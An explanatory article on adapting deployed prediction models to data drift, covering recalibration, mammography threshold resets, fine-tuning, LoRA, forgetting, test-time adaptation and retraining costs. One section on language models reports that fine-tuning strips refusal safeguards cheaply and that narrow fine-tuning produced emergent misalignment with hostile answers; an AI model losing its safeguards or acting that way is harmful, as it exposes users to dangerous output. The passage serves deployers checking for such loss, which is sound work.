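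The other main approach, which Saerens and colleagues introduced in 2002, estimates the new rate from the scores themselves by repeating two steps. It corrects every score using the current guess at the new rate, then takes the average corrected score as the next guess. At hospital B the guesses start at 10%, rise to 11.1%, 12.2% and 13.2%, and eventually settle at 20%. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) treats this approach and the one based on error rates as the two established families of methods for a model whose workings are hidden.

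*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) reports that the repeated correction has done better in earlier comparisons, provided the scores are carefully calibrated first. The paper's own method starts from the model's most confident predictions and needs weaker calibration. It gave better estimates on two standard image benchmarks, which are much easier than hospital data.

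The repeated correction can still help when a model is poorly calibrated. In a simulation with deliberately distorted scores, *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) found that the correction's estimates got worse as calibration did, but stayed far closer to the true rate than making no correction. If the vendor will not disclose the training rate, the paper suggests using an "implicit prior" instead, which is the outcome rate consistent with the model's own scores. With distorted scores, this worked at least as well as the real training rate.

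### When the correction misleads

The correction goes wrong if the outcome has become more common for a reason the model already takes into account. Suppose the rate rose from 5% to 15% because the hospital now admits older patients, while the risk at each age stayed the same. The model uses age, so its average score has already risen. A patient with a score of 0.20 still has a 20% risk, but the correction would raise the score to 0.46, more than double the true risk. Estimates made without outcomes do not reveal this error because they assume label shift.

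A small sample of outcomes can show whether the original or the corrected scores are right. Among 100 patients with original scores near 0.20, about 20 will have the disease if those scores are still right, and about 46 will if the corrected scores are right. Chance is very unlikely to hide a difference that large.

The rate may also have changed by different amounts in different groups. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) considers a disease that becomes more common in some age groups than in others, while its symptoms at each age stay the same. A single correction factor is then too large for some patients and too small for others, so the deployer needs a separate one for each age group.

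Differences in definitions are harder to detect. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) examines tumour types that have no label in one site's labelling standard. The rate-estimation methods it tested did not reveal the missing labels, so that information had to come from the site's documentation.

### Resetting the operating threshold

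If a score feeds only one yes-or-no decision, moving the threshold has the same effect as recalibrating. Hospital B wants to check every patient with a true risk of 10% or more. It can multiply the odds by 2.25 and keep the threshold at 10%, or leave the scores alone and lower the threshold to 4.7%. Either way, a patient whose original score is 5% triggers an alert.

*Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* (Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, 2021) proves that recalibration gives the greatest clinical benefit when the scores are accurate at the threshold. For example, US guidelines recommend statins above a 7.5% risk of heart disease, so confusing a risk of 6% with one of 9% matters more than confusing 30% with 40%. However, a new threshold is not enough if doctors read the scores directly or the hospital adds them up to forecast demand for beds.

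Breast screening provides the best evidence on thresholds. Researchers in Scotland ran a commercial AI system on 55,916 past screens, taken on a model of X-ray machine on which the system had never been evaluated. At the vendor's preset threshold, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, whereas the screening service had recalled 5.0%. The threshold was the problem, since the system's ranking was excellent, with an AUROC of 0.95.

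The researchers then gave the vendor 16,204 screens, some of them from outside this set, to choose a local threshold. This revealed another fault. On four of the machines, the monthly share of women the AI system recalled jumped from 8–13% to 24–39%. Each jump coincided with an update to that machine's imaging software. The AI system had not changed, and the human reader's recall rate showed no similar jump.

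The vendor then set one threshold for images from before the update (0.27) and another for those after it (0.43). There were so few cancers after the update that the vendor needed 35 extra cases to set the thresholds. On the 45,444 original screens not used to set them, the recall rate fell from 48.3% at the preset threshold to 13.0% at the new ones. The share of screen-detected cancers that the system flagged also fell, from 98.3% to 91.4%, compared with 86.1% for the first human reader. With the new thresholds, the system would still have recalled more than twice as many women as that reader did.

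*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in live use. The researchers ran Google's mammography system at 12 London sites, without affecting care, using thresholds based on images from around 2016. In the first two weeks, the system flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%.

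Since few outcomes were available, the team used the recall rate as a guide and aimed to keep the system within 2 percentage points of the first reader. After the reset, the system flagged 6.7% at the first service and 10.0% at the second, compared with a human rate of 4.7% at both. It therefore just met the target at the first service but missed it by more than 3 points at the second. The recall rate is an imperfect guide because it rises both when a system raises more false alarms and when more women have cancer. Kelly and colleagues expect new thresholds to deal with moderate drift, but think that major changes in imaging may require retraining.

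In the Swiss study *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested another commercial system on 22,673 mammograms from three makes of machine. With a single threshold, the system flagged 18.6% of the mammograms. Giving each machine its own threshold reduced this to 12.7%, while the share of cancers flagged rose slightly, from 83.8% to 85.4%.

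On the Philips machine, even the best threshold caught only 77% of cancers, while the radiologists had caught 94%. The system gave cancers on that machine a median score of 28 out of 100, compared with about 75 on the other two machines. Blum and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few Philips images, and suggest that a screening programme might choose not to use the system on such a machine. Their figures are based on 130 cancers, and they chose and tested the thresholds on the same images, so thresholds set this way would probably do a little worse on new patients.

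A deployer needs to record which machine and software version produced each input, so that it can set a separate threshold for each and notice when an update makes a threshold obsolete. It should also check whether it is allowed to change thresholds, since the law can treat that as a change to the product.

*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that automates part of this work. After a change of scanner or software, the method adjusts the new scores, without using outcomes, so that their distribution matches the old one. Some of the team worked for the vendor of the system in the Scottish study. The method suits a change in equipment but not a change in patients, because if cancer has become more common, matching the old distribution hides the increase.

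### Harmonising the inputs

Sometimes the deployer can remove the difference before the data reach the model, for instance by converting units or mapping new diagnosis codes to old ones. For medical images, *Causality matters in medical imaging* describes aligning each scan to a standard position and resampling it to a standard resolution. These steps suit differences between scanners, but they cannot help if the disease itself looks different at the new site or if doctors there define it differently.

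Harmonising can also leave differences that nobody has identified. *The silent trial* describes a model for obstructed kidneys that did much worse in a trial run than in development. The new images looked different from the old ones even after identical cropping and normalisation. The patients were also younger, and more of them had a blocked right kidney. Adding age and the side of the blockage to the model improved its AUROC only slightly. Before relying on a conversion, a deployer should therefore test it on some cases with known outcomes and check that the model's accuracy recovers.

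### Passing unfamiliar cases to staff

A deployer can also stop using the model for some cases, which is known as abstention. The simplest rules depend on facts about the input. Google's mammography system, for example, rejects images that are too small, sets with missing views and images of women with breast implants. In the workflow that Kelly and colleagues propose, the system replaces one of two human readers, but both still read the cases it cannot process. In their simulation, the workflow reduced initial human readings by 46.4%, instead of the 50% expected if the system could process every case.

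Other rules come from measured errors. In the earlier example, a model is wrong on 5% of cases in group A and 26% in group B, and each group supplies half of the cases. If staff handle group B, the model's error rate falls from 15.5% to 5%, but it handles only half of the cases. Whether this is an improvement overall depends on how accurate the staff are and whether they have time.

Staff can review only the cases in which the model is least confident, those with scores near the threshold. This works for cases that resemble the training data but are hard to judge. It is less safe for unfamiliar ones, because neural networks often give overconfident scores. In the Swiss study, many of the cancers imaged on Philips machines had low scores, so a rule based on confidence would have treated them as clearly healthy, while a rule based on the make of machine would have sent them to a radiologist.

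### Changing a language model's prompts and documents

With a language model, the deployer can also change the text that the model receives along with each case. Suppose a bank uses a hosted model to sort customer complaints, then launches a new kind of account. The model was not trained on complaints about it and files them under the wrong heading. The bank can add a definition of the new category to the prompt (the standing instructions), perhaps with a few correctly sorted examples. The weights stay the same, and the bank can undo the change at once.

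If the problem is outdated facts, it is often better to change the documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and inserts them into the prompt. When the bank changes its fees, it can add the new fee schedule for later answers to draw on, but it must also remove the old one, or the search may return both. If answers are still wrong, staff should check whether the search found the right passage. If it did not, the fault lies in the search or the documents, and rewording the instructions is unlikely to help.

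Prompt changes are less predictable than recalibration. A new intercept moves every score by a known amount and preserves the ranking, but a new sentence in a prompt can change the model's answer on any case, including ones it used to get right. The bank should therefore rerun a fixed set of old complaints after each edit, as well as the new ones that led to the edit.

Label shift needs a different approach, because telling the model in the prompt that a type of complaint is now three times as common may have too much effect or none. If the service returns probabilities, the bank can correct them with the factor r. If it returns only a category, the bank can still use the method based on error rates to estimate how common each type of complaint has become, but not to correct individual cases.

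## How is the model itself adapted, and what can be lost?

Recalibration does not change how a model ranks cases. If the ranking has got worse, someone has to change the model's weights. That requires a copy of the model or a vendor willing to do the training, and usually recent cases with known outcomes.

Most of the methods use the same basic procedure. Training software runs the model on a batch of cases and calculates a loss, which grows as the predictions move away from the true outcomes. For each weight, the software works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Retraining from scratch starts with random weights, while fine-tuning starts with the existing ones.

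### Reweighting the old cases

Under pure covariate shift, the old cases still show the right risk for each kind of patient, but in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects the proportions. It multiplies the loss on each old case by

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

and then trains the model again. Suppose the vendor has 1,000 old cases, 800 from group A and 200 from group B, and half of the deployer's new cases come from group B. Each old case from group A then counts 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 times, and each one from group B counts 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 times.

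When a model has dozens of inputs, developers can't count the cases for every combination, so they train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If there are equal numbers of both and the classifier gives a case a probability d of being new, the case's importance is d / (1 − d). The method needs only the inputs of the new cases, but it needs both the inputs and the outcomes of the old ones, which usually only the vendor has.

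Reweighting reduces precision. A common estimate of how many equally weighted cases would give the same precision is (Σw)² / Σw², which is 640 in this example. If group B had supplied only 20 of the 1,000 old cases, it would be 78, because those 20 cases would carry half of the total weight. Reweighting may also have little effect on large neural networks, since they can fit every training case almost perfectly whatever its weight.

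Reweighting does not correct concept drift, and a data fault such as failed record matching can make it overweight the wrong cases.

### Training only some of the layers

A neural network processes each case in layers. The early layers of an image model detect simple features such as edges and colours, later ones combine them, and the last layer turns the combined features into a score for each class. To retrain only the last layer, a developer runs the new cases through the earlier layers and fits a regression from the resulting features to the new outcomes. This takes little computation and relatively few cases. Unlike recalibration, it can change how the model ranks cases, but it cannot help if the features no longer predict the outcomes.

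Fine-tuning other layers may work better. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned different parts of an image model on a small set of labelled cases from a new setting. One task used medical images from different hospitals, and the other used satellite images of buildings and land use from different regions and years. The figures show percent accuracy in the new setting.

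| Layers trained | Hospital images | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 35.5 |
| All | 92.3 | 38.9 |
| First (embedding) layer | 95.6 | 36.0 |
| First three | 92.5 | 39.8 |
| Last three | 87.5 | 44.9 |
| Last | 90.1 | 36.9 |

The hospitals' images differed mainly in lighting, so changing how the model processes pixels was enough. Buildings in different regions differ in shape and spacing, which later layers handle. Training every layer on a small dataset can disturb layers that already worked well. In a separate test on corrupted images, however, this disadvantage shrank as the number of labelled cases grew.

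A deployer has to test which layers to train. The researchers used labelled cases from the new setting to choose their training settings, and some results varied widely between runs (the 36.9% for the last layer has a standard deviation of 5.5 points). They also tried choosing layers automatically, based on how much training would change each one. This could beat training all the layers, but not a good choice made by hand.

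### Low-rank adapters

Large models have so many weights that training them all is expensive. Low-rank adaptation, introduced in *LoRA* (2021), trains a small addition instead. A layer of a language model multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, W, with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W as it is and replaces it in the calculation with

W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is much smaller than d or k. Training changes only A and B.

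In a layer with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning changes all 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 8, LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% as many. It trains fewer numbers because it restricts BA, the change it makes to the original weights W. At rank 1, for example, every row of BA is a multiple of the same list of numbers. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) notes that developers can add BA to W once after training, so that the adapted model runs as fast as the original. They can also keep the adapter as a separate small file and remove it to get the old model back. The adapter only fits the model it was trained on, so it becomes useless if the vendor retires that model.

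Training fewer parameters does not necessarily reduce accuracy. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on classifying whether prompts are safe, using 15 training runs for each method. With a learning rate chosen separately for each method, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, close enough to count as equivalent. An earlier comparison had been inconclusive, and changing LoRA's learning rate alone raised its score by 1.88 points.

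### Retraining on old and new cases together

A vendor that still has the training data can pool them with the deployer's recent cases and train a new model from scratch. It first has to convert both datasets to the same units, codes and outcome definition. It then has to calibrate the new model and choose a new threshold, because the new scores will not mean the same as the old ones.

Pooling helps most when new cases are scarce, as they were in each quarter of the lung transplant study.

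Under concept drift, however, the old cases are partly out of date. Suppose patients with certain readings used to have a 10% risk and now have a 20% risk, and the pool contains 9,000 old cases and 1,000 new ones. The model then learns a risk of (900 + 200) / 10,000 = 11%. Counting each new case nine times raises this to 15%, and weighting gives 20% only if the old cases are left out entirely. The vendor can instead add the period or the hospital as an input, which lets the model learn a different risk for each while still using all the cases to learn what has stayed the same.

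### Catastrophic forgetting

Fine-tuning lowers the loss on new cases but does nothing to preserve accuracy on old ones. Because both depend on the same weights, the model can lose abilities it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This may not matter if the old kind of case no longer occurs, but it matters a great deal to a hospital that still sees both kinds, or one whose recent data happen to contain no examples of a rare disease.

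In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) measured the loss in CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web. They fine-tuned it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, and tested it on ImageNet and on five related collections that included sketches and sculptures.

| Version | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on the other five |
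|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Last layer trained | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| All layers trained | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of the original and fully trained weights | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Training all the layers instead of just the last one gained 1 point on ImageNet but lost 4 points on other collections. A deployer that tested only on its new data would have chosen the version that lost more on the other collections. The effect of the learning rate was even harder to see from the ImageNet scores. Two learning rates whose scores differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet differed by as much as 8 points on the other collections. A deployer therefore needs test cases from the old distribution as well as the new one.

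LoRA's reputation for forgetting less than full fine-tuning comes from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). After further training on computer code, models adapted with LoRA scored 0.617 on tests of their earlier abilities, compared with 0.545 after full fine-tuning. After training on mathematics, there was almost no difference (0.616 and 0.613). *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a much larger gap when BERT, an older language model, was trained on several tasks in turn. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA. The fully fine-tuned model still had the higher average accuracy at the end, 64.5% against 59.5%, because it had learned more.

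Other recent studies found the opposite. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduced the 2024 finding when it used only the learning rate at which each method learned best. When it also tried lower rates, it always found a fully fine-tuned version that had learned more and forgotten less than LoRA. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) had already found that LoRA usually forgets less but can forget more at high learning rates. Much of the disagreement seems to come from the learning rate, so a deployer cannot assume that LoRA will protect the model's old abilities.

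### Replaying old data

The most direct remedy is to mix old cases into the new training data, which is known as replay. The loss becomes

total loss = loss on new cases + λ × loss on old cases

where a larger λ gives more protection to the old abilities. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) calls replay the most effective remedy, but points out that the original training data are rarely available for modern language models.

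A language model can generate a substitute for its old training data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model to add numbers, then to reverse digits, then to sort them, and then to do another kind of addition. Training on each new task wiped out its accuracy on the earlier ones. When the researchers had the model write examples of the old tasks before each new one and included these in training, it forgot none of the old tasks.

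They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model with about a billion weights, on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Given only a marker that opens a text, the model produced passages resembling its original training data. During fine-tuning, the researchers penalised any difference between the new and old models' predictions on these passages, which almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. The same penalty worked just as well on public text from another model's training data. But when they trained the model to predict that public text instead of applying the penalty, it forgot more than it did after fine-tuning on Verilog alone, perhaps because it was learning another new kind of text.

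Even with replay, a model needs spare capacity to learn new information. Marek and colleagues trained small models on a mix of English and Spanish, then fine-tuned them on Spanish. A model trained on 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight could improve its Spanish and keep its English. A model of the same kind trained on 17,000 tokens per weight had little spare capacity, so it could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. Small models that have been trained for very long, which are popular because they are cheap to run, may therefore be the hardest to adapt without loss.

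*Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) tested full fine-tuning, LoRA and replay on a more practical problem. It trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on text that other models had written from 178 official Brazilian treatment guidelines. The other tests in the table cover medicine and university entrance questions in Portuguese, as well as instruction following. All figures are accuracy in percent.

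| Version | True/false guideline statements | Open guideline questions | Average of five other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.4 | 27.9 | 68.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 71.1 | 86.3 | 64.1 |
| LoRA | 70.3 | 77.1 | 61.1 |
| Full fine-tuning with replay | 69.2 | 80.0 | 64.3 |

LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning. Replay barely reduced forgetting and lowered the score on the open questions by 6 points. With a smaller set of training texts, replay had slightly raised the score on the other tests, from 66.9% to 67.4%. The replayed text was general English web pages, a rough stand-in for the model's real training data. Marek and colleagues' result suggests that a penalty on changed predictions might have worked better.

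### Training the last layer first, and averaging the weights

Some forgetting happens at the start of fine-tuning. If the last layer is new or badly suited to the task, its early errors cause large changes in the layers before it, which may not have needed changing. Kumar and colleagues, as summarised by Wortsman and colleagues, therefore train the last layer alone first, then the whole network. The last layer's errors are smaller by then, so the other layers change less.

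Wortsman and colleagues' own remedy, WiSE-FT, works after fine-tuning. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones, the final weights are

θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

The last row of the CLIP table shows this averaging with α = 0.5. The averaged model did better than both the original and the fine-tuned version on ImageNet and on the other collections. On six further kinds of shift, averaging raised accuracy by 1.7 to 23.2 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and lowered it by at most 0.3 points on the data used for fine-tuning. Trying another value of α requires testing but no more training, and the finished model is no slower to run.

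Averaging works only if the two sets of weights are closely related. The average of two networks trained from different random starts usually performs no better than guessing, so a vendor cannot average its old model with one retrained from scratch. The original model must also be able to do the task already. For models that lack a suitable last layer, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) trains only that layer first, then the other layers, and averages the weights from before and after the second step. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies averaging to language models that solve mathematics problems, where it preserves the variety of answers that long fine-tuning tends to reduce.

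### When the data keep changing

Averaging protects old abilities, but it is a poor way to prepare a model for future data. *Temporal Generalization* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2025) tracked models over months or years on tasks such as summarising news, sorting academic papers and classifying satellite images. On news, a model trained once in January 2012 had about 30% higher perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than one updated every month.

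The researchers then tried to anticipate the change using only past versions of each model. They tried averaging the past weights and, separately, extrapolating the trend from one version to the next. Neither method consistently beat using the latest version unchanged. Shrinking all the latest weights slightly towards zero was the only method that never did noticeable harm.

Methods that take time into account during training may do better. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) trains adapters whose values change with time, a method that ranked first in nine of ten settings on real data. But the method needs labelled cases from a series of past periods, which a deployer that has just noticed a problem may not have. Fine-tuning on the latest cases is simpler, and Madaan and colleagues' results show that it is hard to beat.

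### Adapting without outcomes

Test-time adaptation changes a model during use, from incoming inputs alone. The best-known method comes from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*. It relies on the fact that models are usually right more often when they are more certain. Tent measures uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

where p_c is the predicted probability of class c. With two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69, a 90–10 prediction 0.33 and a 99–1 prediction 0.06. Tent changes the model so that its predictions on the new cases have lower entropy.

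To keep the changes small, it works only on the normalisation layers, which put the features inside a network on a common scale. These layers turn each feature value z into

γ · (z − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are weights set by training. For each batch of new cases, Tent first replaces the training data's μ and σ with those of the batch. If a new scanner makes every image darker, for example, this step removes much of the difference. The model then makes its predictions, and Tent moves γ and β one small step towards lower entropy before the next batch arrives. These make up less than 1% of the weights, but changing them requires full access to the model.

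On ImageNet images with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% from updating only μ and σ. On a smaller benchmark with 100 classes, it cut the error rate from 67.2% to 37.3%. But when Wang and colleagues applied a model trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

Tent relies on the model's certainty, which is an unreliable substitute for outcomes. Like accuracy estimates made without outcomes, Tent misses concept drift. When such drift occurs, it keeps making the model more confident in predictions that are now wrong. The model's probabilities may also need recalibration, because Tent pushes them towards 0 and 1 whether or not the model has become more accurate.

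### How test-time adaptation fails

A model can reach the lowest possible entropy by putting every case in the same class with complete confidence. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) showed this failure in a standard image network that was right on 18.0% of heavily corrupted ImageNet images without adaptation. With Tent, accuracy fell to 2.3% when different corruptions were mixed, to 2.1% when the images arrived sorted by class, and to 0.1% when they arrived one at a time, which is no better than guessing among the 1,000 classes.

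The order of the images matters because Tent calculates μ and σ from the current batch. If every image in a batch shows a dog, subtracting the batch average removes part of what makes them look like dogs. A clinic that sees all its cancer patients on the same morning could cause a similar problem. A batch of only one image provides hardly any data for estimating an average.

Networks whose normalisation does not depend on the batch are more stable, but Tent can still make them collapse. Niu and colleagues' method, SAR, skips the most uncertain cases, looks for weights where small changes barely affect entropy, and restores the original weights if entropy falls suspiciously low. It raised the accuracy of one of these networks from about 30% to between 56% and 58% in all three difficult conditions.

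Collapse remains a problem in newer methods. In *The Batch Size Can Be One*, Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) ran recent methods 100 times on images with artificial fog. Some collapsed in up to two thirds of the runs, while their own method never did. Before any new data arrive, their method uses the original model to determine where the features of each class should lie. During use, it stores one input for each class, regularly checks how the changed model classifies these inputs, and restores the original weights if the model assigns too many of them to a few classes. A deployer could add a similar check to other methods, but these tests used artificial corruptions and cannot show how well it would work in a hospital.

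The method's settings are also hard to choose, because without outcomes there is no direct way to tell which learning rate is best. Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, compared several ways of choosing. On a set of corrupted images, the unadapted model was right 53.6% of the time. Tent reached 60.2% when the researchers chose its settings using the true labels of all the test images, which is how many papers obtain their results. When they chose the settings that gave the lowest entropy, accuracy was 5.3%, because the collapsed versions had the lowest entropy. When they chose using labels for only 100 random images, accuracy was 59.2%.

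This weakens the case for adapting a model without outcomes, since a deployer needs some outcomes anyway. The deployer might do better to use them as labels for fine-tuning a few layers. In Lee, Chen and colleagues' experiments on corrupted images, training the early layers helped even with one labelled image per class.

Evidence from real changes in data is mixed. *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models* (Lee, Pradeepkumar and Sun, 2026) tested three methods on recordings of brain activity, for tasks such as detecting seizures and identifying stages of sleep. Tent and SHOT, which both change the model's weights, often made the models worse. For example, when the recordings came from electrodes in the ear instead of on the scalp, Tent lowered one model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) by 6.4 points.

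The third method, T3A, raised it by 4.8 points. T3A leaves almost the whole network unchanged. It takes the new cases that the model classifies with confidence, averages their features within each predicted class, and compares later cases with those averages. It was the only method with an average gain in each of the study's three kinds of setting, but it too made the models worse on one dataset, which contained normal and abnormal recordings.

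Test-time adaptation did better in *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts* (Turnbull, Grover and colleagues, 2026), which measured gains of up to 11.34% when models were moved between real collections of faces. Tent did best when the new images were clean, T3A when they differed greatly from the old ones, and SHOT when they were noisier. *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (2024) found that, for satellite images that change over the years, methods based on normalisation fell to nearly random guessing with the smallest batches. These results give no general rule for choosing a method in advance. A deployer that uses test-time adaptation should keep the original model running for comparison, regularly check both models against a sample of true outcomes, and be able to switch back at once.

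### Side effects in language models

Fine-tuning a language model for one task can change how it behaves on others. After fine-tuning, the Brazilian healthcare model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 79.7% to 69.3%. The model also became more agreeable. In a test where half of the guideline statements were false, the share it called true rose from 49.9% to 58.9%. Further training that rewarded correct verdicts lowered that share to 53.0%.

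Fine-tuning also made the model worse at using documents. When the developers gave the original model relevant passages from the guidelines, it judged 90.0% of the statements correctly. The fine-tuned model scored only 73.9% with the same kind of help, apparently because it relied on its training instead of the passages. The extra training on verdicts fixed this too, raising the score to 95.3%. Without documents, that final version scored 83.9%, below the original model's 90.0% with them. This supports updating the documents before the weights when facts have gone out of date.

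The most serious side effect is weakened safeguards. Vendors train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but the models can lose this training as easily as any other. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reviews the evidence. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, made models refuse fewer harmful requests. As few as ten examples were enough when they were designed to remove the safeguards. Lermen and colleagues later used LoRA to undo a model's safety training for less than $200.

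In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on a narrow task, writing computer code with security holes, began to give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. They named this effect emergent misalignment. According to the audio paper's summary, it happened in up to half of cases. Later research traced the effect to features inside the model that correspond to a misaligned persona, and found that fine-tuning on harmless data can suppress them. Deployers are more likely to train a model on bad examples by accident than on purpose, since a company's old code or customer messages may contain some that nobody has noticed.

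The audio paper shows that the problem extends beyond text. Models that accept speech and other sounds lost some of their safeguards after fine-tuning on harmless audio, and how much they lost depended on the part of the model that converts sound into features. For example, a deployer that fine-tunes a model to recognise a regional accent could weaken its refusals even if none of the training examples were harmful.

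Replay may help here as well. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) lists compromised safety among the possible effects of forgetting. Jupiter-N's developers mixed in some of the original model's public instruction data, along with new examples generated by the original model. A deployer using a hosted service can at least include examples of proper refusals in its training data. It should also run the same set of harmful and harmless requests before and after fine-tuning, since testing only the new task would not reveal a loss of safety.

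### Comparing the methods

The access levels in this table are what a deployer would need to do the work itself. A vendor can use any of the methods on the deployer's behalf.

| Method | Access | New outcomes needed | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Weights with training data | None | A full training run | A few old cases dominate; no help with concept drift |
| Training the last layer | Weights | Few | Low | The earlier layers' features no longer suit the data |
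| Training selected layers | Weights | Few, plus some to choose the layers | Low to moderate | Choosing the wrong layers |
| LoRA | Weights, or hosted fine-tuning that offers it | Moderate number | Moderate | Learning too little; forgetting if the learning rate is too high |
| Full fine-tuning | Weights, or hosted fine-tuning that offers it | Many | High | Forgetting, including lost safeguards |
| Fine-tuning with replay | Weights, plus old or self-generated data | As for fine-tuning | Higher than fine-tuning alone | Unsuitable replay data; slower learning of the new task |
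| Averaging old and new weights | Both sets of weights | Some to choose the mix | Very low after fine-tuning | Failure if the two versions are not closely related |
| Retraining on pooled data | Weights with training data | Many | Highest | Old cases teach an outdated relation |
| Test-time adaptation | Weights | None for the updates, but about 100 to choose settings | Low, but continuous | Sudden collapse without warning |

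## When is retraining worth its cost, and can it backfire?

To retrain a model, an organisation has to collect recent outcomes, train and test a new version, and put it into use. The new version may have faults that the old one lacked. Some organisations retrain on fixed dates and others when a drift alarm goes off. A third approach is to compare the expected cost of retraining with that of waiting.

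### Comparing the costs

Let p be the probability that the data have shifted in a way that harms the model and that retraining can repair. Let C be the full cost of an update, and L the loss that an out-of-date model would cause before the next chance to retrain. Waiting costs p × L on average. Retraining costs C whether or not the shift is real, so it is cheaper when

p × L > C, or p > C / L

Suppose a bank reviews its fraud model every quarter. An update costs $40,000, and an out-of-date model would lose the bank $200,000 over the quarter. Retraining is worth its cost if the probability that the model is out of date is above 40,000 / 200,000 = 0.20. At a probability of 30%, the bank should therefore retrain, even though the model is probably still fine.

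This assumes that the bank can use the new model immediately. If training and testing take a quarter of the period, the bank loses $50,000 during that time whether or not it retrains. Retraining can then save only $150,000, and the threshold rises to 40,000 / 150,000, or about 0.27.

*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Katz, 2026) proposes retraining a model when the expected cost of leaving it out of date exceeds the cost of retraining. Ideally, a model would adjust a little after every new case, but in practice organisations update in batches. Katz calls the gap that builds up between updates "learning debt". The paper presents an argument and no experiments. In its example, retraining costs about $1,000 and out-of-date forecasts cost $500 a day. If the data have certainly shifted, retraining pays when the model would otherwise stay out of date for more than two days. If the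 probability of a shift is 50%, the threshold rises to four days.

The costs are usually rough guesses, so Katz recommends halving and doubling them to see whether the decision changes. For the bank, doubling the cost of the update or halving the possible saving raises the threshold from 0.27 to 0.53. Halving the cost or doubling the saving lowers it to 0.13. At a probability of 0.7, the bank should retrain in all cases, but at 0.3 it needs better cost estimates.

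The probability p must also be estimated, because an alarm alone does not give it. Suppose harmful shifts occur in 10% of quarters, and the alarm detects 80% of them but also goes off in 10% of the quarters without one. Over 1,000 quarters there would be 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so after an alarm p is 80 / 170, or 47%. That justifies retraining at a threshold of 0.27 but not at 0.53.

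Katz also suggests fitting a small model to recent cases and comparing it with the deployed model. If the small model is clearly better, the deployed model is probably out of date. If both do badly, the problem may be in the data feed or the recorded outcomes. A deployer can make this comparison without the vendor's help, as long as it has outcomes.

### Planning several updates

The rule treats each decision separately, but retraining now may make the next update unnecessary. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, therefore look for the whole schedule with the lowest total:

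α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in all periods), where α = c / (e × N)

Here c is the cost of one retraining, e the cost of one error and N the number of predictions per period. If retraining costs $40,000, an error costs $10 and the model makes 100,000 predictions per period, α is 0.04. Retraining is then worth its cost only if the cuts in the error rate, summed over all periods, exceed 4 percentage points, for example 1 point in each of five periods.

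The future error rates are unknown, so the UPF method forecasts them. It records how accurate models trained on successive past periods were on later data, then fits a simple regression to these records to predict the accuracy of the current model and of possible new ones. Because the forecasts are uncertain, UPF compares pessimistic estimates (the 95th percentile) of the costs of retraining and of keeping the old model.

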